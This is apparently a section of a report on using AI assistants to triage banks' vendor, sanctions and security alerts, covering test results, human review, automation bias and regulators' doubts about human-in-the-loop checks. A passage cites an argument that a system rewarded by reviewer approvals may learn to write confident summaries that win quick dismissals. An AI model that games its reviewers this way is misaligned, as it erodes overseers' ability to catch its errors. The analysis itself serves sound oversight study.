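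The cost rule alone is not enough for sanctions alerts. International standards require banks to apply financial sanctions without delay, and as Huyut notes, clearing a listed person by mistake is a sanctions breach. The bank cannot excuse that breach by showing that the review would have cost more than the expected fine. Huyut's results lead to a narrow version of automatic clearance, in which a fixed rule checks the dates and a person reviews every doubt about a name.

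Mandatory rules should run separately from the scoring model, so that the assistant escalates an alert if a rule applies or the score is high enough. Rigg advises treating the output of rules engines as a hard constraint that agents may never bypass and only people may override. A written instruction to a language model is a weaker safeguard than a separate rule, because the model may fail to follow it.

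Even a well-designed rule depends on the earlier steps. Suppose the bank escalates every claim of theft from a vendor that holds customer data. The Pellbrook alert has no vendor attached to it, so the rule does not apply. At least one rule therefore has to work on the raw alert. For example, the bank could require a second search, using web addresses and former names, for every leak-site entry without a match, and send the entry to a person if that search is inconclusive.

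However, each extra rule adds alerts to the queue. If mandatory alerts fill all 20 daily places, the score no longer affects which alerts get reviewed, and reviewers may start to rush through the alerts that the rules were meant to ensure were checked properly.

### The option to abstain

An assistant can also abstain, passing an alert to a person without scoring it. Good reasons to abstain include unreadable text, a missing or doubtful match, conflicting ownership records and a type of event that is new to the system. An assistant without this option has to score these alerts anyway, and their scores will look as reliable as any others.

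When the cut-off is low, uncertainty about an alert's probability of being material is usually a reason to send it for review. Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to an alert having a 0.02% or a 1% chance of being material. The average is 0.51%, about five times the 0.1% cut-off, so the alert goes to review, even though the lower figure alone would justify closing it.

In Torres and colleagues' design, "monitor" is a middle option between dismissing and escalating an alert. If a monitored alert has no owner and no review date, the firm has in effect closed it. The assistant can also abstain, but if it does so on half its alerts, it saves little work. A sudden rise in the abstention rate may mean that a data feed has failed or that the vendor register is out of date.

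If the assistant had abstained on alerts with no match and left them to a reviewer, that would have been enough to stop Pellbrook's next transfer of files. A reviewer who looked up the old web address would have arrived at Corvane's site and recognised the vendor. If 12 of the 40 alerts that Friday evening had no match, reviewing them all at $50 each would have cost $600.

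## How accurate AI triage has been in tests

A bank that lets an AI assistant close alerts needs to know how many material ones it will close by mistake, but nobody appears to have published an independent estimate for third-party risk alerts. Smith and colleagues say that even in sanctions matching, almost all testing before the release of their public data took place in vendors' own laboratories. Supervisors do test the earlier step of raising alerts. FIN-FSA's *thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026), from the Finnish financial supervisor, tested firms' systems with names from UN, EU and national lists. Such a test can show whether a listed name sets off an alert, but not what an AI assistant would then do with the alert.

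Tests on other kinds of alert are the nearest substitute, and they differ a good deal in how they established which alerts really mattered.

### Adverse news and credit warnings

Chernakov and colleagues tested their news-screening agent on four groups of people: computer-science researchers, holders of public office, people on regulators' watchlists and people under US sanctions. They ran it with Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. With all three models, average scores rose in the expected order. Researchers averaged at most 0.03, office-holders 0.06 to 0.09, people on watchlists about 0.17 and sanctioned people 0.73 to 0.86.

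These averages do not give recall or precision. The test also treated group membership as the truth, so it does not show whether a given person had bad press for the agent to find. Sanctioned people are probably an easy case, because a web search for their names is likely to return the sanctions notice itself. The watchlist group is closer to what a bank looks for in vendor news, since it can include people whom regulators have fined or banned. Its highest average was 0.179. Because scores can't fall below zero, a firm that escalated only scores of 0.5 or more would have closed at least 64% of this group. A lower cut-off would catch more, but the averages do not show how many harmless people it would also flag. The test also covered only people, while most vendors are companies.

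*Modeling Institutional Credit Risk with Financial News* (2020) tests predictions about counterparties against credit-rating downgrades, which are a firmer standard because a company's rating either falls or it doesn't. Adding news to an existing statistical model raised recall from 69.5% to 74.6%, while news alone reached 54.2%. A team that could review only the 10% of companies with the highest predicted risk would have covered 74.6% of the downgrades. Reviewing 20% would have covered 83.1%, still missing about one downgrade in six. The model predates today's language models, and a downgrade is often a late sign of trouble.

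*Design of a Deep Learning Credit Risk Early Warning System* (2026) describes a newer system that reached 91.2% accuracy on anonymised customer risk records. It gave an average of 28 days' warning, compared with 7 days for traditional systems and 16 for commercial ones. The three extra weeks over traditional systems could let a bank reduce its exposure in an orderly way. But the average warning time covers only the failures the system predicted, and a system can have high overall accuracy and still miss failures.

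### Money-laundering alerts

Torres and colleagues compared their evidence-checking system with five simpler methods on synthetic money-laundering data. Their main dataset contains 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions. Its creators fitted a statistical model to confidential records from Spar Nord, a Danish bank, and used the model to generate artificial cases. Torres and colleagues treated the alerts labelled suspicious as the ones to escalate. Where the data included dates, they trained on the earliest 70% of alerts and tested on the latest 20%, which is closer to real use than a random split.

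They report two summary measures. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. A system with 60% precision and 75% recall scores 0.67, while one with 10% precision and 90% recall scores 0.18.

F1 describes a system at a single cut-off, whereas the precision-recall area covers every cut-off, because it is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at each one. Lowering the cut-off escalates more alerts, so recall rises and precision usually falls. A system that ranks every suspicious alert above every harmless one has an area of 1. A random ranking has an area roughly equal to the share of alerts that are suspicious.

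| Method | Precision-recall area | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.41 | 18% | 78% | 0.29 |
| Classifier using alert features | 0.63 | 42% | 66% | 0.51 |
| Classifier using the transaction network | 0.69 | 46% | 71% | 0.56 |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 31% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Language model with retrieval | 0.71 | 49% | 73% | 0.59 |
| Full evidence-checking system | 0.75 | 53% | 75% | 0.62 |

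Most of the language model's improvement came from retrieval, which raised the area under the curve from 0.52 to 0.71. Changing or removing evidence and running the case again added another 0.04. Retrieval also made the written reasons more reliable. When the model worked alone, 62% of its citations pointed to a document that was in the evidence, compared with 98% in the full system. The share of outputs that failed a check for invented policy was 14% for the model alone and 2% for the full system.

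The plain rules had the highest recall. For every 100 suspicious alerts, they would escalate about 433 alerts and find 78 of the suspicious ones, while the full system would escalate about 142 and find 75. The full system would give reviewers two-thirds fewer alerts to read but miss three more suspicious ones. With the costs used earlier, $50 for a review and $50,000 for a missed material alert, it would save roughly $15,000 on reviews and lose an extra $150,000 on missed alerts. This comparison is a little unfair to the full system, because its operator could lower the cut-off to match the rules' recall and would probably still escalate far fewer alerts.

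F1 hides this choice because it weights precision and recall equally. A system with 95% recall and 46% precision would also score 0.62, but it would miss only 5 of every 100 suspicious alerts, compared with 25 for the full system. For a bank that stands to lose much more from a missed alert than from an unnecessary review, recall at a manageable workload is a better basis for comparison.

Torres and colleagues warn that methods can overfit to synthetic patterns and that the gains may not carry over to live use. They describe the language models they tested only as a large general-purpose one and a smaller, cheaper one, so readers can't tell how dated the results are.

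### Sanctions alerts

Tests on sanctions data use real lists but often invented customers. In a preliminary Federal Reserve staff paper, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared four families of language models with common name-matching algorithms. On average across a range of cut-offs, the language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best algorithm and raised detection by 11%, so the fall in false positives did not come from missing more listed names.

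Allen and Hatfield expect payment checks to use language models only after faster software, because of the models' cost and delay. They think language models could have a larger role in slower processes, such as account opening and lending. Most vendor alerts are similar to these slower processes, since a few seconds of computing make no difference to a breach notice.

Their test covers the comparison of names and addresses, while Huyut tested the decision to close an alert, which is closer to triage. The data contained 1,200 invented customers based on people on the UK and EU lists and 11,000 who were not on them, so the right answers were known. A name search produced 5,823 alerts. Three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, then decided each alert under the same written policy.

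| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate every alert | 0% | 135.5 |
| Rule that checks dates of birth | 1.8% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 0.6 |

On these figures, Gemma made 98% fewer innocent escalations than the rule and missed slightly fewer listed people. All three models passed a safety test that Huyut had registered in advance, which required a model's miss rate, allowing for chance, to be less than 2 percentage points above the rule's.

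But the rule should not have missed anyone, because Huyut meant every listed customer to have a date of birth compatible under the policy. A fault in the program that generated the customers gave 21 of them conflicting dates, so the rule was right to clear them. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%. The upper limits of the difference were then 2.5 to 3.2 points, and all three models failed the safety test. Huyut reports both results and recommends inspecting the data whenever a simple rule that should make no errors on a test set makes one.

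The models' miss rates cover only people for whom the name search had raised an alert. The search had already missed 6.9% of the listed customers, several times as many as any model wrongly cleared. A bank that tested only the language model would overlook most of the listed customers its screening missed.

Vendor alerts differ from this test in two ways. Companies have no date of birth, so a bank would need registration numbers or web addresses for the exact comparison. After identifying the right company, the assistant also has to judge whether the event matters, which it doesn't need to do when the policy is to escalate every possible match.

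### Security alerts

The most detailed study of how agents fail is *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. It replays four days of recorded network activity that includes a multi-stage attack. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 belonged to the attack, according to annotations in the recording. Each agent started with a single alert, searched the logs and decided whether to escalate or dismiss it. All the main results use the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1.

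AI agents organised in five common ways missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The best agent was also the simplest, running up to three searches and making a decision in one pass. The worst wrote and answered its own checking questions, and used more than six times as much text as the best.

Empty searches were a major reason that attack alerts were wrongly dismissed. One design, which chose each search based on the results of the previous one, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean only that the agent looked in the wrong place, as with a search for "Pellbrook" in the vendor register.

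Asking an agent to reconsider its own decisions made them less accurate overall. In one design, the review stage corrected 16 errors and introduced 79. In another, it corrected 25 and introduced 132. The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, although only dismissal rules out human review.

The paper then tests a redesign called AIDA. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. A "false positive" verdict from the third agent dismisses the alert, so a mistaken dismissal is final unless someone checks the closed alerts. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts (7 of 225) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. About 0.7% of the alerts it dismissed were attacks (the false omission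 rate). It cost around 11 cents an alert, compared with under 2 cents for the simplest design.

The mix of alerts in the test weakens that result. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so simply escalating every alert from those two rules would find 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both counts. AIDA did not have this information, and the other designs did badly on the same alerts, so the improvement is real. But the test mostly measures how well a system recognises two kinds of web scanning. Only five attack alerts were of other kinds, and AIDA missed four of them.

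A second recording had a wider mix of attacks but only 337 alerts, of which 20 were real. AIDA found 19. With so few cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) relies on an even smaller test. An agent built on a Mistral model had perfect precision and recall on six synthetic alerts, while fixed rules had a recall of 75%. With only six alerts, 75% must mean that the rules caught three of four attacks, so the agent caught just one more. A system that catches only half of all attacks would catch all four about 6% of the time.

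*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that used far more data and also measured speed and cost. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B and Llama 3 8B to give three to five short reasons before grading an alert's risk. Human experts had supplied the correct grades. On held-out alerts from a log of 100,000, the system graded 94.2% correctly, taking 2.31 seconds per alert. A version trained to reason at length graded 90.1% correctly in 3.89 seconds, an ordinary classifier 82.1%, and a model with no special training 67.2%. The short reasons used 29% less text than the long ones, which lowers the running cost by about the same proportion.

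Recall for high and critical risks was 93.5%. Zhao and colleagues consider missing the other 6.5% acceptable where other defences exist. Security teams often have such defences, but a bank that closes its only alert about a problem at a vendor may not hear of it again until the vendor reports it.

### Choosing which answers a person should check

Some firms will use an AI assistant to answer questions about a third party's accounts, and their staff will have time to check only some of the answers. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested ways of choosing which answers to check. Three small models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, answered about 6,100 questions that each required a calculation from a company filing. Scored against the correct answers in the dataset, the models got between 60% and 70% right.

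Consistency was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When a model gave the same answer in eight further attempts, that answer was still wrong roughly 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Wang therefore trained a simple classifier to flag doubtful answers using the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing an answer.

| How reviewers choose 20% of answers | Qwen: errors caught | Llama: errors caught | Gemma: errors caught |
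|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| By asking the model whether it was right | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| By the classifier's ranking | 45% | 38% | 44% |

About 30% of Qwen's answers were wrong, so reviewers who saw only 20% of its answers could have caught at most two-thirds of the errors. Catching 45% of the errors is a good result given that limit, but it still leaves roughly one in five of the unchecked answers wrong. An amount of review that looks generous may be far too small when the model makes this many mistakes.

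The method works only on models that a firm runs itself, because outside suppliers do not normally give access to activations. Wang did not test it on alerts. A bank could try using it to choose which closed alerts to check, but would first need a set of closed alerts that people had investigated.

### Results on one kind of alert may not hold for another

Zhao and colleagues tested their trained system on a separate set of 10,000 network records that contained unfamiliar types of attack. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 72.1%. Recall for high and critical risks fell from 93.5% to 68.3%, which means the system would miss about 32 of every 100 serious alerts, up from six or seven. Training on 500 examples of the new kind, probably more than a small bank could supply, raised recall to 80.1%, and a more elaborate method raised it to 85.9%.

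All of those were still security alerts. Wang found a similar loss when moving between two sets of questions about company filings. A classifier trained on one set and used on the other typically did worse than the model's own confidence signals.

Two of the studies used the same model, Gemma 4 31B, which allows a more direct comparison. In Huyut's sanctions test, it escalated only 7 of 1,653 innocent customers who had alerts, but it missed some listed people. In AIDA, it caught all 54 attacks in a sample of 300 alerts, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. The policies and prompts also differed, so the alerts alone don't explain the contrast. Even so, a bank could not have predicted from either test whether the model would be too strict or too lenient in the other.

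Some of the difference comes from the instructions. The prompt in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), another test on security alerts, tells the model that legitimate activity often looks suspicious and lists examples such as nightly backups and staff travel. A vendor-alert prompt would need its own list, perhaps including planned maintenance, routine refinancing and companies with similar names. Testing would be needed to find out how well a model applies that list.

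The types of failure are more likely to carry over to vendor alerts than the percentages. With any alert that requires research, an AI could treat an empty search as proof of safety or make a decision that contradicts its own reasons. The percentages depend on how common material alerts are, how clear the evidence is and how the designer set the cut-off, all of which will differ for vendors.

### What software companies report

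The published case closest to vendor-alert triage comes from Castellum.AI, which sells the AI agents used in it. *Scaling L1 Alert Resolution with AI Agents* describes a Fortune 50 company, with more than 30,000 alerts a year, that used the agents on sanctions, political-exposure and adverse-news alerts about suppliers, vendors and distributors. Castellum.AI reports that the agents cut review time by 80% and freed over 4,000 analyst hours a year. It describes the client as a global corporate, which suggests that the client is not a bank.

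The figures are plausible as workload figures. Saving 4,000 hours on 30,000 alerts comes to 8 minutes an alert. If that was 80% of the original review time, analysts had been spending about 10 minutes on each alert, which is reasonable for a first look. According to the same page, the agents eliminated 80% of false positives. That is different from saving 80% of the time, and the two percentages would match only if false positives had taken up nearly all of the analysts' time.

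Castellum.AI gives no recall figure, and recall can't be calculated from the time saved. Suppose 60 of the 30,000 alerts are material and an assistant closes 24,000 without review. A perfect assistant would close none of the 60, while one that chose alerts at random would close about 48. If every alert takes the same time to read, both save 80% of the work, and either vendor could advertise 4,000 hours saved. The firm could tell the assistants apart only by investigating some of the closed alerts. Missing material alerts can even increase the time saved, because they usually take longer to investigate than harmless ones.

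Claims about false positives have a similar weakness. Sayari (2026) reports that a top bank's false-positive volume was "meaningfully reduced" after it adopted software that connects company registers, ownership records and sanctions lists. That would be valuable if the bank still found as many true matches as before. A buyer can ask the seller for the numbers of false positives and true matches on the same alerts, which Allen and Hatfield provide for their test, and ask who decided which matches were true.

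### Older and newer models

None of the models named in these tests is among the strongest on sale in autumn 2026. Huyut's three are the most recent, but they are mid-sized and ran with extended reasoning switched off. Huyut notes that larger models, or models that reason at length, might do better, which seems likely for tasks such as reading a confused news story or recognising a foreign spelling.

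Larger models have not reliably performed better so far. With AIDA's design and the same 300 security alerts, Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 with an F1 of 0.952. GPT-OSS 120B, which has about 13 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5 9B, scored 0.717, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.656.

Newer models sometimes repeat the mistakes of older ones. In Huyut's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still treated tiny differences in dates as conflicts, although they were not conflicts under the policy it was given. It wrongly cleared 21 listed people, 20 of whom had such a difference.

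## Where human validation fits and how reviewers behave

Tests of AI triage usually score the AI assistant alone. In a bank, a person often then reviews the alert, and the bank acts only if that reviewer recognises the problem. How much the reviewer adds depends on what the assistant shows them, how they respond to its advice and whether colleagues act on their verdict.

### Four ways to divide the work

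An assistant may just sort the queue, or it may close alerts without anyone reading them. Two common compromises fall between these extremes.

| Arrangement | What a person sees | What nobody sees | Best case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders the queue | Every alert in its original form, if time allows | Alerts at the bottom when time runs out | A mistake causes a delay rather than a miss |
| Summarises and recommends | A summary and a proposed outcome for every alert | Source text that the summary omits and the reviewer does not open | Reviewers get the relevant records without searching for them |
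| Closes some alerts, and people check a sample | Escalated alerts and a few closed ones | Closed alerts outside the sample | It saves work and still gives an estimate of the misses |
| Closes alerts with no routine check | Escalated alerts only | Every closed alert, unless later trouble brings it back | It suits exact, narrow tasks where an error costs little |

If the assistant had only sorted that Friday's 40 alerts, the Pellbrook entry would probably have come last, because it matched no vendor. At ten minutes an alert, one reviewer starting on Monday morning would have reached it that afternoon or evening, about three days before Corvane's own notice. But sorting doesn't reduce the time spent reading, so a team that cannot clear its queue will leave the lowest-ranked alerts unread at the end of the day.

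Summaries save time, and software companies now sell AI vendor reviews that leave the approval to a person. Help Net Security's *Trustero automates vendor document reviews with human approval* describes a product that reads a vendor's documents, compares them with the customer's policies and proposes a risk verdict. A Trustero executive says the team's time then goes to "the approval decision, not the analysis". A reviewer who has done none of the analysis may find it hard to tell whether the verdict is right.

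Closing some alerts without human review makes sense when there are far more than staff can read. The bank then learns about its misses mainly from the sample of closed alerts that staff check, so the sample's size and selection matter a good deal. Closing alerts with no routine check is easiest to defend for exact copies of an alert that someone is already reviewing, though a fault in the copy-detecting rule could still go unnoticed for months.

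The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, lists a finer scale of six forms of human oversight in its June 2026 consultation, according to law firm Freshfields' summary, *AI in financial services* (2026). The forms range from a person approving every decision, through exception-based review, to high-level command. The FSB wants firms to match the form to the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use. A bank could therefore let software close duplicate alerts while a person reads every report of stolen customer data.

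### Recall multiplies along the chain

Suppose 100 material alerts arrive over a year. The assistant escalates 95 of them, and reviewers recognise 80% of those 95 as material. The bank catches 76:

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

The assistant closed five of the 24 missed alerts, and reviewers dismissed the other 19. Raising the assistant's recall from 95% to 99% would increase overall recall to about 79%, while raising the reviewers' figure from 80% to 90% would increase it to about 86%. A bank in this position would gain more from helping its reviewers than from buying a better model.

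The reviewers' recognition rate has to be measured on the alerts they receive. If the assistant tends to close the obscure cases, the remaining alerts will be easier, and reviewers may recognise a larger share of them than they would in a mixed set.

The detection rates of earlier steps multiply in the same way. In Huyut's sanctions test, the name search and the best of the three models together flagged about 92% of listed customers. If human reviewers recognised 80% of those, the whole process would catch about 73% of listed customers.

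Few firms know how accurate their reviewers are. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, had to assume a figure. Its simulated analysts stop 85% of fraudulent payments from hijacked accounts, but only 55% of those in which a fraudster talked the victim into paying. If an assistant with 95% recall screens the payments first, the combined rates are 81% and 52%. *PixSim* acknowledges that its figures for review accuracy and review time are not calibrated, and that its staffing results depend on them.

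Requiring people to approve closures corrects the assistant's mistakes only when reviewers catch them, so the value of this step depends on how often reviewers disagree when they should. Suppose the assistant recommends dismissing the five material alerts that it would otherwise have closed. If reviewers accept nine in ten of these recommendations, they save half an alert on average, and the total rises from 76 to 76.5. If they overturn three of the five, it rises to 79.

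### When a recommendation helps the reviewer

A recommendation can rescue an alert that the reviewer would have missed, or talk the reviewer out of a correct answer. Let *r* be the share of material alerts that reviewers recognise unaided, *a* the share for which the assistant correctly recommends action, and *b* the share that both would get right. Reviewers accept a share *g* of the recommendations that would correct them and a share *h* of those that would mislead them. Their new recall is

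*r* + *g*(*a* − *b*) − *h*(*r* − *b*).

If reviewers cannot tell good advice from bad, *g* and *h* are equal, and the formula reduces to *r* + *g*(*a* − *r*). The recommendation then helps only if the assistant is right more often than the reviewer. If *r* is 80% and *g* is 50%, an assistant that is right 90% of the time raises the reviewers' recall to 85%, and one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to 70%.

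Reviewers who can tell helpful corrections from harmful ones do much better. Suppose they accept 80% of the helpful corrections and only 20% of the harmful ones, and their errors are unrelated to the assistant's, so that *b* is 72%. Recall rises to about 93%, which is higher than either achieves alone. If the assistant instead recognises everything the reviewer does plus another tenth of the material alerts, *b* is 80% but recall reaches only 88%, because the reviewer adds no knowledge and sometimes rejects good advice.

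*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. It splits the effect of AI advice into the value of the new information and a penalty for misusing it. The person alone, the AI alone or the two together may perform best, depending on the AI's ability and how much its information overlaps with the person's. An AI that uses the same news stories as the reviewer may therefore add less than a weaker one that checks ownership records.

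*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with losses in decision-making tasks and gains in content creation. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, so it may not apply to current tools.

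Medical studies offer a useful comparison because they also involve rare problems. In *RareLens* (2026), AI help substantially improved physicians' work on rare diseases, but physicians with that help still did worse than the model alone. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found gains of 10 to 35 percentage points on the more common of its rare diseases and the strongest recovery on the rarest, where doctors had started with their lowest accuracy and so had the most room to improve.

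These comparisons concern correct answers, while the formula above concerns recall alone.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on the two kinds of error this bias produces: errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Errors of omission are more worrying in alert triage because when the AI wrongly dismisses an alert, the reviewer sees nothing that would prompt a second look.

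The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Many alert systems also make it more work to correct the AI, because reviewers can accept a dismissal with one click but must write a reason to overrule it.

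In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI partners and could keep their own answer or switch. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses, and even highly confident participants kept their own answer only 38.1% of the time. This deference mostly helped, since people working alone answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly, while the teams answered 81.7% correctly. Always choosing the team's best AI for the question would have given roughly three-quarters. A vendor-risk specialist should know much more about the subject than those participants did, so the same deference could do more harm.

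*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is a programming study that more closely resembles alert review. Its 36 participants completed tasks with an agent that sometimes gave correct results, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers recorded eye movements, physiological signals, actions and the participants' own reports. Participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects. They ran generic checks that could not reveal the fault, and some misread evidence of it. A wrongly dismissed alert resembles a silent defect because both come with a tidy explanation and no error message. A bank therefore cannot treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the review worked.

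Experienced reviewers with time and a reason to care may resist bad advice better than the headline experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Many of the studies that found the bias used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in or knowledge of what they were judging. All four that did not find it used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. When experts doing their real tasks did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

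Direct evidence on financial and security analysts is thinner. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), three professional fraud analysts reviewed transactions. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) reports that the experiment used 500 transactions with data only, 500 with a model's score added, and 500 for each of three methods of explaining the score. The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions. The analysts differed widely in speed but not significantly in that measure, though with only three people the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The experiment also included sham explanations built from irrelevant features, which are worth copying because they would show a bank whether its reviewers find sham reasons as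 persuasive as real ones.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examines an agent that can depart from a fraud classifier's verdict and explain why. The agent's coherent reasons created misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement. The study recommends measuring reliance on an explanation separately from reliance on the verdict, because one can be less trustworthy than the other.

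Security teams seem to use language models mainly to understand alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a field study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group of queries, 31%, was about the meaning of computer commands. According to *REFINE* (2026), that research shows that analysts want help with understanding more than with decisions. The alert-screening survey also covers a trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot with 149 novices, who worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product without blinding, and nobody outside the company has repeated it.

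### Missed targets when targets are rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. In the experiment that made this effect well known, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists repeat findings for baggage images, mammograms and road hazards. In actual cancer screening and airport checks, the share of cases containing a target is well below 1%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

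Even experts miss more targets when targets are rare. *The message matters* cites estimates that radiologists miss 20% to 40% of cancers at the first screening, and research that attributes some of those misses to rarity. Many cancers are also hard to see, so rarity does not explain the whole figure.

Triage could reduce the problem by making material alerts more common among those people read. Suppose ten of 1,000 alerts are material and reviewers who read them all recognise 70%, the rate in Wolfe's experiment when targets were rarest. An assistant with 95% recall that escalates 100 alerts raises the material share from 1% to nearly 10%. Even though the assistant misses 5% of material alerts, triage followed by human review finds more of them than full review does if reviewers recognise more than about 74% of those they receive (70/95). However, Wolfe's percentages come from people searching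 pictures, which is a different task from judging a written notice.

Summaries and recommendations do not have this benefit if reviewers must still go through all 1,000 alerts. Seeing "recommend dismissal" several hundred times in a row may even strengthen their expectation that nothing is wrong.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts to counter the effect that fell short. Showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at did not help, nor did splitting the image into two parts. Having two people search the same image gave mixed results. A forced delay before answering did not remove the effect, which suggests that a countdown timer on the "close" button may not make reviewers careful.

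### The case that oversight degrades the overseer

Some critics think the problem gets worse the longer people supervise AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. Agents that carry out many steps produce more plans, searches and text than a person can follow. People must judge each approval request while trying to do their own work, and they soon approve out of habit.

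Mitchell and colleagues also argue that reviewers lose practice over time, because someone who no longer investigates cases gets worse at recognising a bad investigation. They take this from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case it cannot handle.

If developers train the system to treat reviewers' approvals as success, a tired reviewer's quick approval rewards whatever the system produced. The system may then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that encourage more quick approvals. In alert triage, this adds to the problem of using past closures as training labels, because the summaries could drift towards whatever gets reviewers to accept a dismissal.

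The three parts of this argument have different support. Experiments support the claim that people over-trust advice in the moment. For lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of sustained AI use, measurements of brain activity during essay writing and developers' own accounts. They present the training loop as a possibility. Much of their evidence on agents comes from programming, where *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also documents the shortcuts developers use to manage review work. None of this evidence covers bank staff who read vendor alerts.

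Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. Their argument is weaker for alerts, because a reviewer of the Corvane case evaluates a finished file, much as a search user evaluates results, and the case can usually wait ten minutes. Reviewers' loss of practice still seems a fair concern, especially in a two-person team with nobody else to notice it.

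They argue that better explanations will not solve the problem, because explanations rely on the same attention that is failing and can increase unjustified trust. They also want organisational measures, such as breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. For example, a vendor-risk team could investigate a few alerts from scratch each week without AI.

### Officials' doubts about the human check

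Some financial regulators doubt for other reasons that a person at the end of the process is a sufficient safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that Bank of England and FSB executives considered overall accountability more important. According to the article's opening, regulators warned that checking individual outputs does not adequately manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before generative AI.

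Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra that a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) had already reported similar concerns from industry participants, who saw traditional validation methods coming under strain.

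The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports that Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), wants human checks at numerous points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. The EBA writes rules for banks in the European Union.

The positions are closer than they look. Breeden was discussing agents that trade and make payments at machine speed, where an approval step could defeat the purpose. Vendor alerts rarely need an answer within seconds. The May warning implies that the person accountable for triage must answer for the alerts the assistant closed and the names it failed to match, which a reviewer of individual cases never sees, but it does not make individual checks useless. The checks along the way that Merkeviciute prefers would have suited the Pellbrook alert, which failed at entity matching,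 before any reviewer could approve or reject it.

### A first reading without the recommendation

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own view before they see the assistant's. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports a similar pattern in radiology, where over-reliance on computer marks is particularly harmful when the marks appear at the start and less harmful when they appear after the clinician's first decision.

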